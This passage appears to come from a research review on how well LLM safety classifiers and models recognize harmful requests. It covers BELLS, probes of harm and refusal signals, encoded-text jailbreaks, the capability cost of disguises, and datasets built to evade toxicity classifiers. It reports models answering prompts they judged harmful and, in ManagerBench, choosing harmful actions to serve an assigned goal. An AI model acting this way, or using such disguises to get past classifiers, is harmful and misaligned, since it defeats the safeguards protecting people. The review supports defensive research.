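The paper prints the first two columns of figures the other way round, apparently because it mislabeled them. As printed, LLM Guard catches 79.9% of plain harmful prompts and 0.2% of disguised ones. But the paper's breakdown by category shows LLM Guard flagging at most 3.3% of the plain prompts in any category. For eight of the eleven systems, the average of these category figures is within about one percentage point of the figure that the paper labels as disguised. The paper's text also describes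 LLM Guard and Prompt Guard as good at catching some disguised prompts but poor at catching direct questions.

The error does not affect the ranking, because the BELLS score weights the two rates equally. The score is a quarter of the recall on plain prompts, plus a quarter of the recall on disguised prompts, plus half the share of harmless prompts that the system lets through. A system that flags every prompt or none scores 0.5. GPT-4 came first with 0.926 and Prompt Guard last with 0.646. All six general models ranked above all five filters, though the gap between Mistral Large (0.825) and NeMo (0.820) is negligible. NeMo, though counted as a filter, also runs a general model, GPT-3.5, with more detailed instructions.

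LLM Guard and Prompt Guard mostly detect a prompt's disguise rather than its harm. Their makers designed them to catch manipulation attempts, so they unsurprisingly let through a bluntly worded request for a bomb. According to the team's blog post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, some filters flag any question in a familiar disguise, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The BELLS score leaves out harmless prompts in disguise, so this mistake doesn't lower it.

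The comparison among general models also has flaws. The systems' recall is hard to compare because their false-positive rates differed. Mistral Large and GPT-4 caught nearly the same share of plain harmful prompts, but Mistral Large wrongly flagged seven times as many harmless ones. GPT-4 also supplied the first round of labels for the dataset, which may have helped its score, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts. Even GPT-4's 1.5% false-positive rate would be very high for a public chatbot, since it is about 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newer classifier system refuses.

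How often the models flagged prompts depended heavily on the type of harm. Every general model flagged all 30 plain prompts about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The same models flagged only 3% to 30% of prompts asking for the kind of expert advice a professional would normally give. More computing power would probably not close that gap, because people disagree about whether a chatbot should give such advice.

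Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general ability matters more than specialized training for detecting misuse. Later results for better filters don't support such a broad conclusion. *Prefix Probing* compared recognizers on five public test sets by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. Eight general models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored between 82.9 and 86.7 when asked directly whether a prompt was unsafe. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with only 0.6 billion parameters, scored 84.5. Guard developers may have trained on data that resembles these public tests, which could inflate their models' scores. Still, the result shows that a small recognizer can match a model a hundred times its size on familiar kinds of request.

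### Answering what the model has judged harmful

Mariaccia and colleagues also checked whether models acted on their own judgments. They call a model incoherent on a prompt if it judges the prompt harmful but answers it, or judges it benign but refuses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was incoherent on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large and Grok 2 on more than 50%.

The chart behind the figures for Claude and Mistral counts both kinds of mismatch, although the paper's abstract describes the figures as rates of answering requests that the model had identified as harmful. The test also covered prompts of every severity, both plain and disguised, according to the blog post. The share of prompts that a model both judged harmful and answered could therefore be well below 30% or 50%. The answers were not necessarily harmful, either. For example, one borderline prompt in the dataset is a question about where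 to get a free copy of Photoshop. A model that must choose between 0 and 1 might label this harmful and then suggest a free trial, and neither response would be wrong.

*Prefix Probing* reports a stricter experiment, which asked models first for a verdict and then for an answer. The harmful prompts came from a moderation dataset released by OpenAI, and a separate tool classified each answer as harmful or not. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-8B recognized the risk but still wrote a harmful answer for about 5% of the harmful prompts. This is much lower than the BELLS figures, partly because the test counts only one kind of mismatch and requires the answer to be harmful. However, the tool checked for toxic content, and a toxic answer can be useless to somebody who wants to cause harm.

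The most detailed measurements from 2026 are in Bugaud's *Unpredictable Safety*. Bugaud wrote 140 scenarios in seven areas, including human trafficking, corruption, labor abuses and surveillance, and gave each to five open-weight models in two forms. One form asked the model, as an auditor or advocate might, to identify the harm and recommend protections. The other asked for help committing it. One of the five models, Gemma 3, graded all the replies, including its own. Bugaud counted how often a model identified the harm well in the first form and gave substantive help in the second.

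The rate was 4% for trafficking, 13% for corruption, 39% for labor abuses, 53% for scientific fraud and 79% for surveillance. A model that described in detail why a surveillance system would violate civil liberties would usually design one when asked. But Bugaud's first question indicates that there is a harm to find, so it tests whether the model can explain a harm, which is easier than noticing one in an ordinary-looking request. Bugaud also observes that the law seldom imposes criminal penalties in the areas with the highest rates. Some developers may have decided that their models should help with workplace monitoring despite the ethical concerns. In that case the model is following its training, and the disagreement is about the policy.

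Bugaud repeated the experiment with five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, accessed through a commercial programming tool. Averaged over the seven areas, Claude Opus 4.7 gave substantive help in 0.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.2%, GPT-5.2 in 9.0% and GPT-4.1 in 12.6%. A model that rarely helps can have few cases in which it recognizes a harm and helps anyway. The tool may add its own instructions and filters, so the low rates may not be due to the models alone. Still, the results show that the large mismatches in BELLS are not a fixed property of language models.

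Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked each model to predict whether it would refuse a request, then gave it the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. In 60 of its 63 wrong predictions, Claude Sonnet 4 said it would refuse and then didn't. Its errors were most common on requests that Gondil had classed as likely harmful, which it refused about half the time. Predicting a refusal differs from judging harm, since a model can expect to answer a request it considers harmful. The pattern is still similar, in that Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter when predicting its response than when responding.

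The mismatch also appears outside chat. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models had to choose between actions on behalf of an organization, and many chose a harmful action because it served their assigned goal. The researchers then asked the models to rate, on a seven-point scale, which of two options was more harmful. The models' ratings were broadly similar to people's, so their choices did not come from an unusual idea of harm.

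### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Researchers can also look inside the model for the gap between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. Each layer of a language model represents every word fragment in the text as a long list of numbers. To find a *direction* for harmfulness, researchers average these lists over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. They can then measure how far any new request lies along that direction.

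*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on two earlier discoveries made this way. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal. Strengthening it makes a model refuse harmless requests. In 2025 Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the user's request, the measured difference between harmful and harmless prompts mainly reflects how harmful the request is. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, it mainly reflects whether the model is about to refuse.

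In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are similar in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in the late ones. Perpendicular directions are independent, so a request can score high on harmfulness and low on refusal, as some disguised requests did. Others lowered the harmfulness signal itself, which means that the model did not detect the harm while reading. The signal rose again once the model began writing a harmful answer, though less for one kind of disguise than for the others. A system that checks only the request would miss this later signal, which is a reason to check answers as well.

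Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the two signals would rise together on harmful requests. Attacks on the retrained models succeeded less than a quarter as often on average, and the models did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests. This fits the idea that attacks had succeeded in large part because recognizing harm was not linked to refusing. But the training also included direct practice in refusing, which would probably have helped by itself.

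*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it follows the two signals as refusal weakens. Companies often adapt a model by training it further on their own data, which can make it refuse less even if the data are harmless. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refuses to explain how to rob a bank, but starts to write a plan after brief training on 1,600 everyday instructions. The same amount of training on school mathematics problems leaves the refusal in place.

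Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, for each of eight original models to detect harmful requests from the model's internal activity. They then applied the unchanged probes to 138 further-trained versions of these models. In 84 of those versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered had risen by at least ten percentage points. If the training had erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, the old probes should have failed.

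Probes at the end of the request worked as well as before. In every version, they classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly and missed at most 3% of the harmful ones, even in a model that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. In the versions with weakened refusal, the signal faded just before the answer began. The typical probe at that position missed 39% of harmful requests, and the signal had shrunk more in models whose refusals had weakened more.

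Even when a probe can read harmfulness from a model's internal signals, the model may not use that information. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this, and also report that their probes worked less well on requests from sources outside their training data. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tests whether agents use such information by altering the internal signals behind an agent's safety verdict. The paper reports that this strongly changed what the agent judged to be safe but had only a weak and unreliable effect on which action it preferred. Information about safety was still readable when the agent chose an action, so the agent had not lost it by then.

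The same distinction applies to models that read pictures. A photograph of railway tracks is harmless, and so is a remark about lying down for a nap, but together they describe a danger. In *Compositional Unalignment*, an audit of such models, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) found that signals that identified these combinations almost perfectly had little control over whether the model refused. Their method for scoring replies to openly harmful requests is useful more widely. One grader decides whether the reply shows awareness of the specific hazard, and another decides whether it withholds the help. A "blind" refusal, which shows no sign of understanding why the request should be refused, therefore does not count as evidence of recognition, although most safety tests would record it as a success.

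### Removing the ability to answer

All these studies compare recognizing harmful requests with answering them in a model that can do both. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tried to remove one ability to see whether the other survived, much as neurologists learn from patients with damage to a small part of the brain.

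They first collected harmful answers from versions of each model whose safeguards they had bypassed. Next they estimated how much each weight, or parameter, contributed to those answers. The starting point is the *loss*, which is higher the less likely the model is to write a given answer:

loss = −log(probability of the answer, given the request)

The score of a weight is its value multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases:

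score = weight × (change in loss per unit of weight)

If a weight is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.2 per unit as the weight grows, the score is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. Setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1, making the harmful answer about 10% less likely. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps produce harmful answers. The score is approximate because it assumes the loss keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches zero. One pass through the data scores every weight, which avoids having to remove billions of weights one by one.

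Many of these weights also support ordinary writing, so Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on harmless tasks and spared those that mattered most there. Of the remaining weights, they set to zero those with the most negative scores on the harmful answers. These were about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

The researchers tested the pruned models on harmful requests that they had not used for scoring, using several methods of getting past refusals. Answers that complied but were useless scored low on their measure of harmfulness. Harmfulness fell sharply in all three main models, which had 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming changed little, while the ability to follow instructions dropped somewhat more. Removing randomly chosen other weights of similar size did not have the same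 effect. Removing weights chosen using one type of harm, such as malicious software, also reduced harmful answers of unrelated types, such as hate speech.

Harmful answers fell partly because the pruned models refused more often, including on harmless questions about finance. But harmful answers also fell in models that the researchers had prevented from refusing. Those models often produced incoherent text instead.

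The pruned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what made a request harmful. They sometimes refused to explain, but once the researchers got past the refusal, the ability was largely intact. Further training on harmful examples restored much of the ability to write harmful answers, so the pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge.

Orgad and colleagues state that they could impair either answering or *refusing* and leave the other intact. Their main result for answering and *recognizing* covers only one direction, in which the model loses harmful answers but keeps recognition. They also report that the weights behind the different abilities hardly overlap. This makes it plausible that a model could lose recognition and still give harmful answers, but does not demonstrate it.

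The opposite case, a model that has lost the ability to recognize harm but can still produce it, matters most for reversals. The demonstrated case is more encouraging. It suggests that a model can recognize harm without being able to write dangerous answers, so a company could in principle build a capable filter that would be of little use to an attacker who stole it. That protection would depend heavily on how much work it takes to restore the missing ability, and further training restored much of it here.

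### Putting the verdict to use

When models fail on plainly worded requests in these experiments, they often recognize the request as harmful but answer it anyway. The obvious remedy is to ask for a verdict first and allow an answer only if the model judges the request harmless. In a small trial, the BELLS team had three general models vote on 100 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. By vote, the models caught 94% of the harmful prompts, compared with 90% for the best single model, a difference of at most four prompts.

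The BELLS team acknowledges that asking a model to check every request it receives could roughly double the cost of running it. Companies have cheaper options, including small guard models and classifiers that use the main model's activations. Like the vote and the model's own check, these options work only if the recognizer can detect the harm. The models in BELLS detected it in nearly every plainly worded question about weapons, but DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large flagged a much smaller share of disguised harmful requests than of plainly worded ones.

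## Measurements on encoded and disguised text

Disguising a request, for example by writing it in code or wrapping it in a story, makes it harder to read for the recognizer and the generator alike. If the recognizer misses the request but the generator can't understand it either, the user gets a useless answer and no reversal has happened. Disguise causes reversals only when the generator handles it better than the recognizer does. The share of harmful requests that end in a reversal is a product:

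reversals = (chance that the recognizer misses the request) × (chance that the generator answers usefully, given the miss)

Suppose that a recognizer misses 5% of harmful requests in plain English and 60% of the same requests in code. Here are invented figures for a weak generator and a strong one:

| | Recognizer misses | Generator then answers usefully | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak generator**, plain English | 5% | 60% | 3% |
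| **Weak generator**, code | 60% | 4% | 2.4% |
| **Strong generator**, plain English | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| **Strong generator**, code | 60% | 80% | 48% |

The code makes misses twelve times as common in both cases. But the weak generator gives only a fifteenth as many useful answers in code, so somebody trying to misuse that model would do slightly better in plain English. The strong generator gives only a ninth fewer useful answers, and reversals become more than ten times as common.

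The chance that the generator gives a harmful answer has to be measured only on the harmful requests that were missed, because those may be written in the hardest codes, where the generator's answers are also worst. Most studies measure either this chance or the chance that a harmful request is missed, but not both, so their results can be combined only roughly.

### What recognizers miss

Ball and colleagues found that encoding text with simple codes raised the miss rate of Meta's guard model Llama Guard 2 from 34% to between 66% and 88%. The miss rate of Google's ShieldGemma was already high and changed less. Both guards date from 2024, and Ball and colleagues did not report how often they flagged harmless text.

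Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, some of them in code. The table gives their F1 scores, out of 100:

| Guard model | Parameters | All prompts | Encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 85.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 88.3 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 billion | 83.5 | 2.3 |
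| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 49.4 | 47.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 60.5 | 47.3 |

The larger PolyGuard model had the best score of the 18 models on the full set and one of the worst on encoded prompts. The three sizes of Qwen3Guard scored almost the same on the full set but very differently on encoded prompts, which suggests that the larger sizes can decode more.

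The ShieldGemma scores are a reason to doubt that. Its two sizes got identical scores on encoded prompts in both languages, and on the answers to them, probably because both models flagged everything. If so, their recall was 100%, and their F1 of 47.3 is what any guard would get by flagging every encoded prompt, which implies that about 31% of those prompts were labeled harmful. Only one of the 18 guards, the larger Llama Guard 3, beat that score by more than about two points. Qwen3Guard's larger versions may simply flag strange text more often.

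The 31% figure is suspicious because the encoded prompts came from a collection of harmful ones. Three large language models chose the labels by majority vote, and they may have labeled some harmful prompts harmless because they failed to decode them. If so, the test penalized guards for correctly flagging those prompts.

A test on Russian text gives clearer evidence because it reports both missed harmful requests and false alarms. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) altered the surface of harmful and harmless requests, though much less than encoding would. The smallest Qwen3Guard model missed 21% of the altered harmful requests and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones. The largest missed 15% and wrongly flagged 5%. Because the largest model made fewer errors of both kinds, a greater tendency to flag requests can't explain the difference.

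Training can partly make up for a guard model's small size. Oblakov and colleagues trained a guard with only 0.6 billion parameters on disguised examples of both harmful and harmless text. It missed 13% of the altered harmful requests, fewer than a Qwen3Guard model thirteen times its size. It also wrongly flagged 13% of the altered harmless requests, and 26% for one kind of alteration, compared with 1.6% for unaltered text. The developers wrote this test set and used it while building the guard, so the results are probably better than they would be on an independent test.

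*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor to the BELLS benchmark, compared 33 recognizers. It included harmless requests in disguise, which the BELLS score had left out. The median detector built to catch manipulation attempts flagged 50.4% of these requests, and the median general model flagged 14.2%. General models also caught more of the harmful requests than these detectors did on three of the four datasets.

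Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but seldom caught more harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while recall barely changed, from 76.6% to 77.7%. Waibl and colleagues conclude that greater ability reduces false alarms but not misses. But a reversal is a miss at a fixed false-positive rate, so Sonnet 4.6 is still the better recognizer. It would probably catch more harm than Sonnet 4.5 if it were allowed the same rate of false alarms. In three of the six pairs of models they compared, however, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms but also caught less harm, which could reflect only a stricter threshold.

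For one class of disguise, 17 of the 19 recognizers tested caught fewer than half of the harmful requests, and the median general model caught about 10%. The risk may be lower than these rates suggest, because similar general models serve as generators. If they can't read the disguise when asked to judge a request, they may not be able to answer it either.

### Rejecting all disguised text

An operator could avoid the decoding problem by blocking any text that looks encoded. Some small generators already behave much like this. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, first in plain text and then encoded. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text. When the requests were encoded, it refused 99% of each.

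Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the encoded harmful requests but only 30% of the encoded harmless ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent. Llama would still look safer than Qwen on a test that sends only harmful requests, as many safety tests do. Both models could usually decode the text when asked, so Llama was not refusing because it couldn't read it. With a second encoding, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so its blanket refusal depended on the encoding.

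Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether refusing all encoded text is the right policy. Few people write to a chatbot in code, so the policy may block few legitimate requests on many services. It would block more on a programming assistant, whose users often paste in encoded data. It also doesn't catch harmful requests disguised in ordinary words, such as those framed as a story.

Unfamiliar languages raise a similar problem, since an operator can't block a language without turning away the people who speak it. However, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which covers 61 model configurations in ten languages, found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, contrary to the usual expectation.

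### What a disguise costs the generator

The *capability cost* of a disguise is the accuracy that a generator loses when it has to read or answer in disguised form. The literature calls it the jailbreak tax, a term that covers every method of getting past a model's safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measure it as a share of normal accuracy:

capability cost = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the attack) ÷ normal accuracy

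An attack that lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60% causes a relative loss of 25%. To measure this loss, researchers need questions with known answers, and few people can say whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made models refuse ordinary questions about mathematics and biology, used eight attacks to get past the refusals, and graded the answers. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while others reduced it by up to 92%.

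They also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and found that for most attacks the loss in answer quality was about as large in the largest model. So in 2025 it was reasonable to think that getting past the safeguards would often spoil the answer, however capable the model was.

Early results from 2026 still showed large losses in accuracy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Its score fell to 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another, relative drops of 56% and 34%.

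Those percentages understate how much ability the model lost, because each question has four options and guessing alone would give about 25%. The first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. The large difference between the two worried the researchers, who thought attackers could probably find disguises that lower the model's accuracy less.

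### The cost shrinks as models improve

In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much broader test in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 attacks to five Claude models. The weakest model was Haiku 4.5, followed by Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Nineteen of the attacks used codes, and most of the 28 came from people who had been trying to defeat real safeguards. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly about biology. Because an attacker would try several ways of asking, the researchers used ten and counted the best result for each attack.

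On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. In percentage points, the loss fell from 20.4 to 7.1, a smaller improvement because stronger models start with higher scores. The loss shrank steadily from model to model on three of the five benchmarks and less regularly on the other two. Even under attack, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning scored higher on all five than Sonnet 4.5 did without an attack.

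For attacks that did not use codes, the loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed low. For complex codes, it fell more gradually and was still noticeable in the strongest models. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models and found that accuracy closely followed whether the model had decoded the question. Opus 4.5 could decode four codes that Haiku 4.5 could not.

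After reading a disguised question, a model still has to work out the answer. The average loss across all models was 12.0% on the benchmark that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needed the most. Zhu and colleagues recount that Guo, Sleight and Roger found in 2025 that models could translate a code accurately and still reason poorly when they had to write their reasoning in it. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the attacks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A disguise that barely affects a factual answer may therefore still impair a model's help with a long project.

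The 2025 and 2026 studies disagree about whether stronger models lose less performance, perhaps partly because they used different attacks. In Nikolić and colleagues' study, the attacks that reduced performance most used another language model to rewrite the request, which can remove or change details that even a stronger generator cannot recover. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and codes, which keep the whole question, and a stronger generator can decode harder codes. Their result therefore applies best to disguises that a capable model can undo.

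The study also covers only one company's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. The fall from 33.1% to 7.7% is still large, and it supports the study's recommendation that companies not rely on disguises to make a model's answers useless.

### Evasion and usefulness together

Besides capability loss, Zhu and colleagues measured something close to the other factor in the product. They sent 25 harmful biology prompts using each attack to the three Claude models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers, and counted how many of the resulting exchanges the latest classifier let through.

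Most of the attacks almost never succeeded. Some complex codes succeeded 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the generator's accuracy by about a third. Attacks found by automated search succeeded most often, 92% to 100% of the time, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

For the complex codes, an attacker would keep roughly 35% to 61% of the unprotected model's usefulness, which is 52% to 92% multiplied by the remaining two-thirds. This estimate is probably too high, because when the generator misreads a code and writes nonsense, the classifier correctly lets the exchange through, but the study counts it as a success for the attacker. The two factors also came from different questions, and with only 25 prompts, each one moves the rate by four percentage points.

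### Whether reversals will become more common

As generators get better at reading disguised text, reversals can increase only up to the recognizer's miss rate. In the invented example, they rose from 2.4% to 48% when a strong generator replaced a weak one and the recognizer stayed the same. A perfect generator would raise them only to 60%, because it can't answer requests that the recognizer stops. Once a generator handles a disguise almost as well as plain text, further progress adds few reversals with that disguise. With the strong generator, a better recognizer that cut the miss rate from 60% to 10% would reduce reversals from 48% to 8%.

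Further growth would have to come from disguises that today's generators can't read. The time-lock theorem covers an extreme case where the generator has so much more computing power than the filter that it can always decode some message the filter cannot. Ordinary codes can have a milder form of this effect. One of Anthropic's systems protected Claude Opus 4 with a final classifier built from Haiku 4.5, which could not decode several of the codes in Zhu and colleagues' study.

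However, a recognizer doesn't always have to decode a request to stop it. It may detect that the text is in code, or detect the harm once the generator starts answering in plain language. This may be why most of the attacks failed against Anthropic's classifier. The classifier may also block coded text whether or not it is harmful. All 25 prompts were harmful, so the test could not show whether it does.

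Recognizers can also improve along with generators. In the newer version of its system, Anthropic replaced a classifier built from Haiku 3.5 with one built from Haiku 4.5. A cheap first classifier now screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the final one, so the first accounts for 77% of the cost of classification. Tripling the final classifier's cost would therefore raise the total by only 46%. An operator could afford a much stronger recognizer this way, as long as the first classifier flags disguised requests as odd and passes them on.

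Another way to keep up with the generator is to look for signs of harm inside it, as Anthropic's probe does. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports tests of such monitors on reworded requests. Set to flag about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, one monitor caught 72% to 79% of the disguised harmful requests that the models had answered. But the monitors did no better than the models' own refusals when the researchers limited them to the refusals' false-alarm rate on reworded harmless prompts.

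Reversals are therefore most likely to increase when an operator upgrades the generator but keeps an old, small guard model. If the operator instead rebuilds the recognizer from newer models and includes the answers in its input, the miss rate could fall as fast as the capability loss does.

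## Human-labeled collections of implied harm

*Implied harm* is harm that readers have to infer from context because the words are ordinary. For example, a chatbot asked about children who worked in factories during the Industrial Revolution might reply that they learned useful skills and that nobody forced them to be there. The reply contains no offensive words, but many readers would take it as a defense of child labor. Unlike a coded request, it can't be decoded to make the harm obvious.

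Researchers ask people to label implied harm because no program can settle whether a judgment about it is right. Most of the resulting collections concern hate speech. People often disagree about the labels, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a recognizer's mistakes.

### Hate speech without slurs

Many early hate-speech classifiers learned from social media posts that researchers had found by searching for offensive words, so they had few examples of hateful statements without slurs. Posts about minorities in these collections were also often hateful, so a classifier could score well by flagging every mention of a minority. In one collection, over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were in toxic posts. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tried to correct both problems with a collection of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be hateful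 and half harmless.

The language model GPT-3 wrote all the statements. For each group, the researchers gathered one set of harmless sentences and one set of hateful sentences without slurs. They showed GPT-3 several sentences from one set and had it write another like them. Of the results, 98.2% contained no words from a list of offensive words. Many of the statements were borderline. In *(De)ToxiGen*, a Microsoft blog post about the project, the researchers say they often had trouble labeling what GPT-3 wrote.

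The collection labels a statement toxic if GPT-3 was shown hateful examples before generating it, regardless of what the statement says. To check these labels, the researchers had three people rate the harmfulness of each of 792 statements, then sorted the ratings into toxic, ambiguous and non-toxic. All three raters agreed on 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed on 93%.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. *Kappa* is a measure that corrects for this:

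kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two people each call 10% of statements toxic. If they chose at random, both would say "toxic" 1% of the time and "harmless" 81% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For ToxiGen, kappa was 0.46, which Hartvigsen and colleagues call moderate and at least as high as in earlier work on hate speech.

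### Replies that classifiers passed

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, studied chatbot replies instead of single statements. Their questions came from BAD, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots into toxic replies. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, wrote implicitly toxic replies when asked to. The researchers trained a smaller model, LLaMA-13B, to imitate these replies. They then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that one model scored as implicitly toxic and that an existing classifier trained on BAD scored as harmless.

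Three people judged each reply to 311 test questions. They considered 57% of GPT-3.5's replies toxic, and 59% of those from the trained model. The table shows how much of this toxic text each of five classifiers missed, with ToxiGen's statements for comparison:

| Classifier | ToxiGen statements | GPT-3.5 replies | Trained model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective API | 72% | 97% | 99.6% |
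| OpenAI's moderation tool | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 34% | 75% | 83% |
| Classifier trained on BAD | 21% | 64% | 90% |
| Davinci-003, an OpenAI language model | 9% | 58% | 63% |

Davinci-003 caught nearly all of ToxiGen's statements but missed more than half of the toxic replies from either model. Wen and colleagues did not report how often the classifiers flagged harmless replies, so the miss rates can't be compared at a fixed false-positive rate. Still, the two commercial tools missed so many toxic replies that they would be of little use against them at their usual settings.

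GPT-3.5 also served as a judge, and it recognized only 68.8% of its own implicitly toxic replies. In most of the single-model experiments described earlier, by contrast, models recognized a harmful request and answered it anyway. But GPT-3.5 had an advantage when writing, because its instructions told it to be toxic. As a judge, it had only the question and the reply, and had to infer the intention.

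Such misses can make a safety measure look better than it is. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) tested a method for making GPT-2 less toxic. The model continued prompts from ToxiGen, and the Perspective API rated 98.5% of the continuations safe. The same tool missed 72% of ToxiGen's toxic statements in the 2023 test, so this rating is weak evidence that the continuations contained no implied hate.

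### Choosing examples because a classifier failed

Both ToxiGen and the 2023 study used a classifier's weaknesses to make some of their text harder to detect. For 14,174 of ToxiGen's statements, a classifier called HateBERT influenced GPT-3's choice of words. The method favored words that lowered HateBERT's toxicity score when GPT-3 was given hateful examples, and words that raised the score when the examples were harmless, so that HateBERT would wrongly flag the resulting harmless statements.

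Hartvigsen and colleagues compared 125 statements written this way with 125 that GPT-3 wrote from the same examples without HateBERT's influence. HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the first group and 16.8% of the second. But among statements based on hateful examples, people considered only 40.3% of the first group toxic, compared with 67.7% of the second, so in many cases the method had removed the harm instead of hiding it.

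The same thing happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded their model only for getting past the classifier. The five classifiers still missed about 86% of the toxic replies on average, but the share of replies that people considered toxic fell from 59% to 21%. A classifier is right to pass the other 79%, but if the researchers had assumed that every reply was toxic, they would have counted those correct verdicts as misses.

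Collecting a classifier's apparent failures can greatly increase the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 1,000 statements are labeled "toxic" but 50 of them are harmless. A classifier correctly passes those 50 and misses 95 of the 950 toxic ones. About a third of its 145 apparent failures are then labeling errors, compared with 5% of the original statements.

A collection of one classifier's failures is also biased against that classifier. Before reinforcement learning, the BAD classifier missed 64% of the LLaMA model's toxic replies, and Davinci-003 missed 58%. After the model was trained against the BAD classifier, they missed 90% and 63%. The BAD classifier now seemed far worse than Davinci-003, even though it had not changed. Such collections are useful for finding and repairing weaknesses, but they can't show how often a classifier fails in ordinary use.

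Training on human-labeled examples can improve detection. Wen and colleagues trained a small classifier on 4,000 labeled toxic replies together with the BAD data. It caught 82% of GPT-3.5's toxic replies and 79% of the trained model's, while the much larger Davinci-003 caught 42% and 37%. The study gives no false-positive rate, so part of the gain may come from flagging more text overall. Still, before this training, the small classifier seems to have been limited more by a lack of suitable examples than by computing power.

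Training a classifier on machine-written text helps it less with text that people write. After training on ToxiGen, HateBERT's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's test statements. On three collections of mostly human-written hate speech, its scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.60 before the training and from 0.66 to 0.71 after it, still closer to chance (0.5) than to a perfect score (1.0).

### Coded words

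Harm can also depend on vocabulary that only some readers know. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels, whose members use invented words, acronyms and ordinary words with a second meaning. Sociologists who specialize in these groups reviewed 3,050 candidate words from each forum. They marked a word as in-group language if seeing it in a neutral setting would make them suspect the writer belonged to the group.

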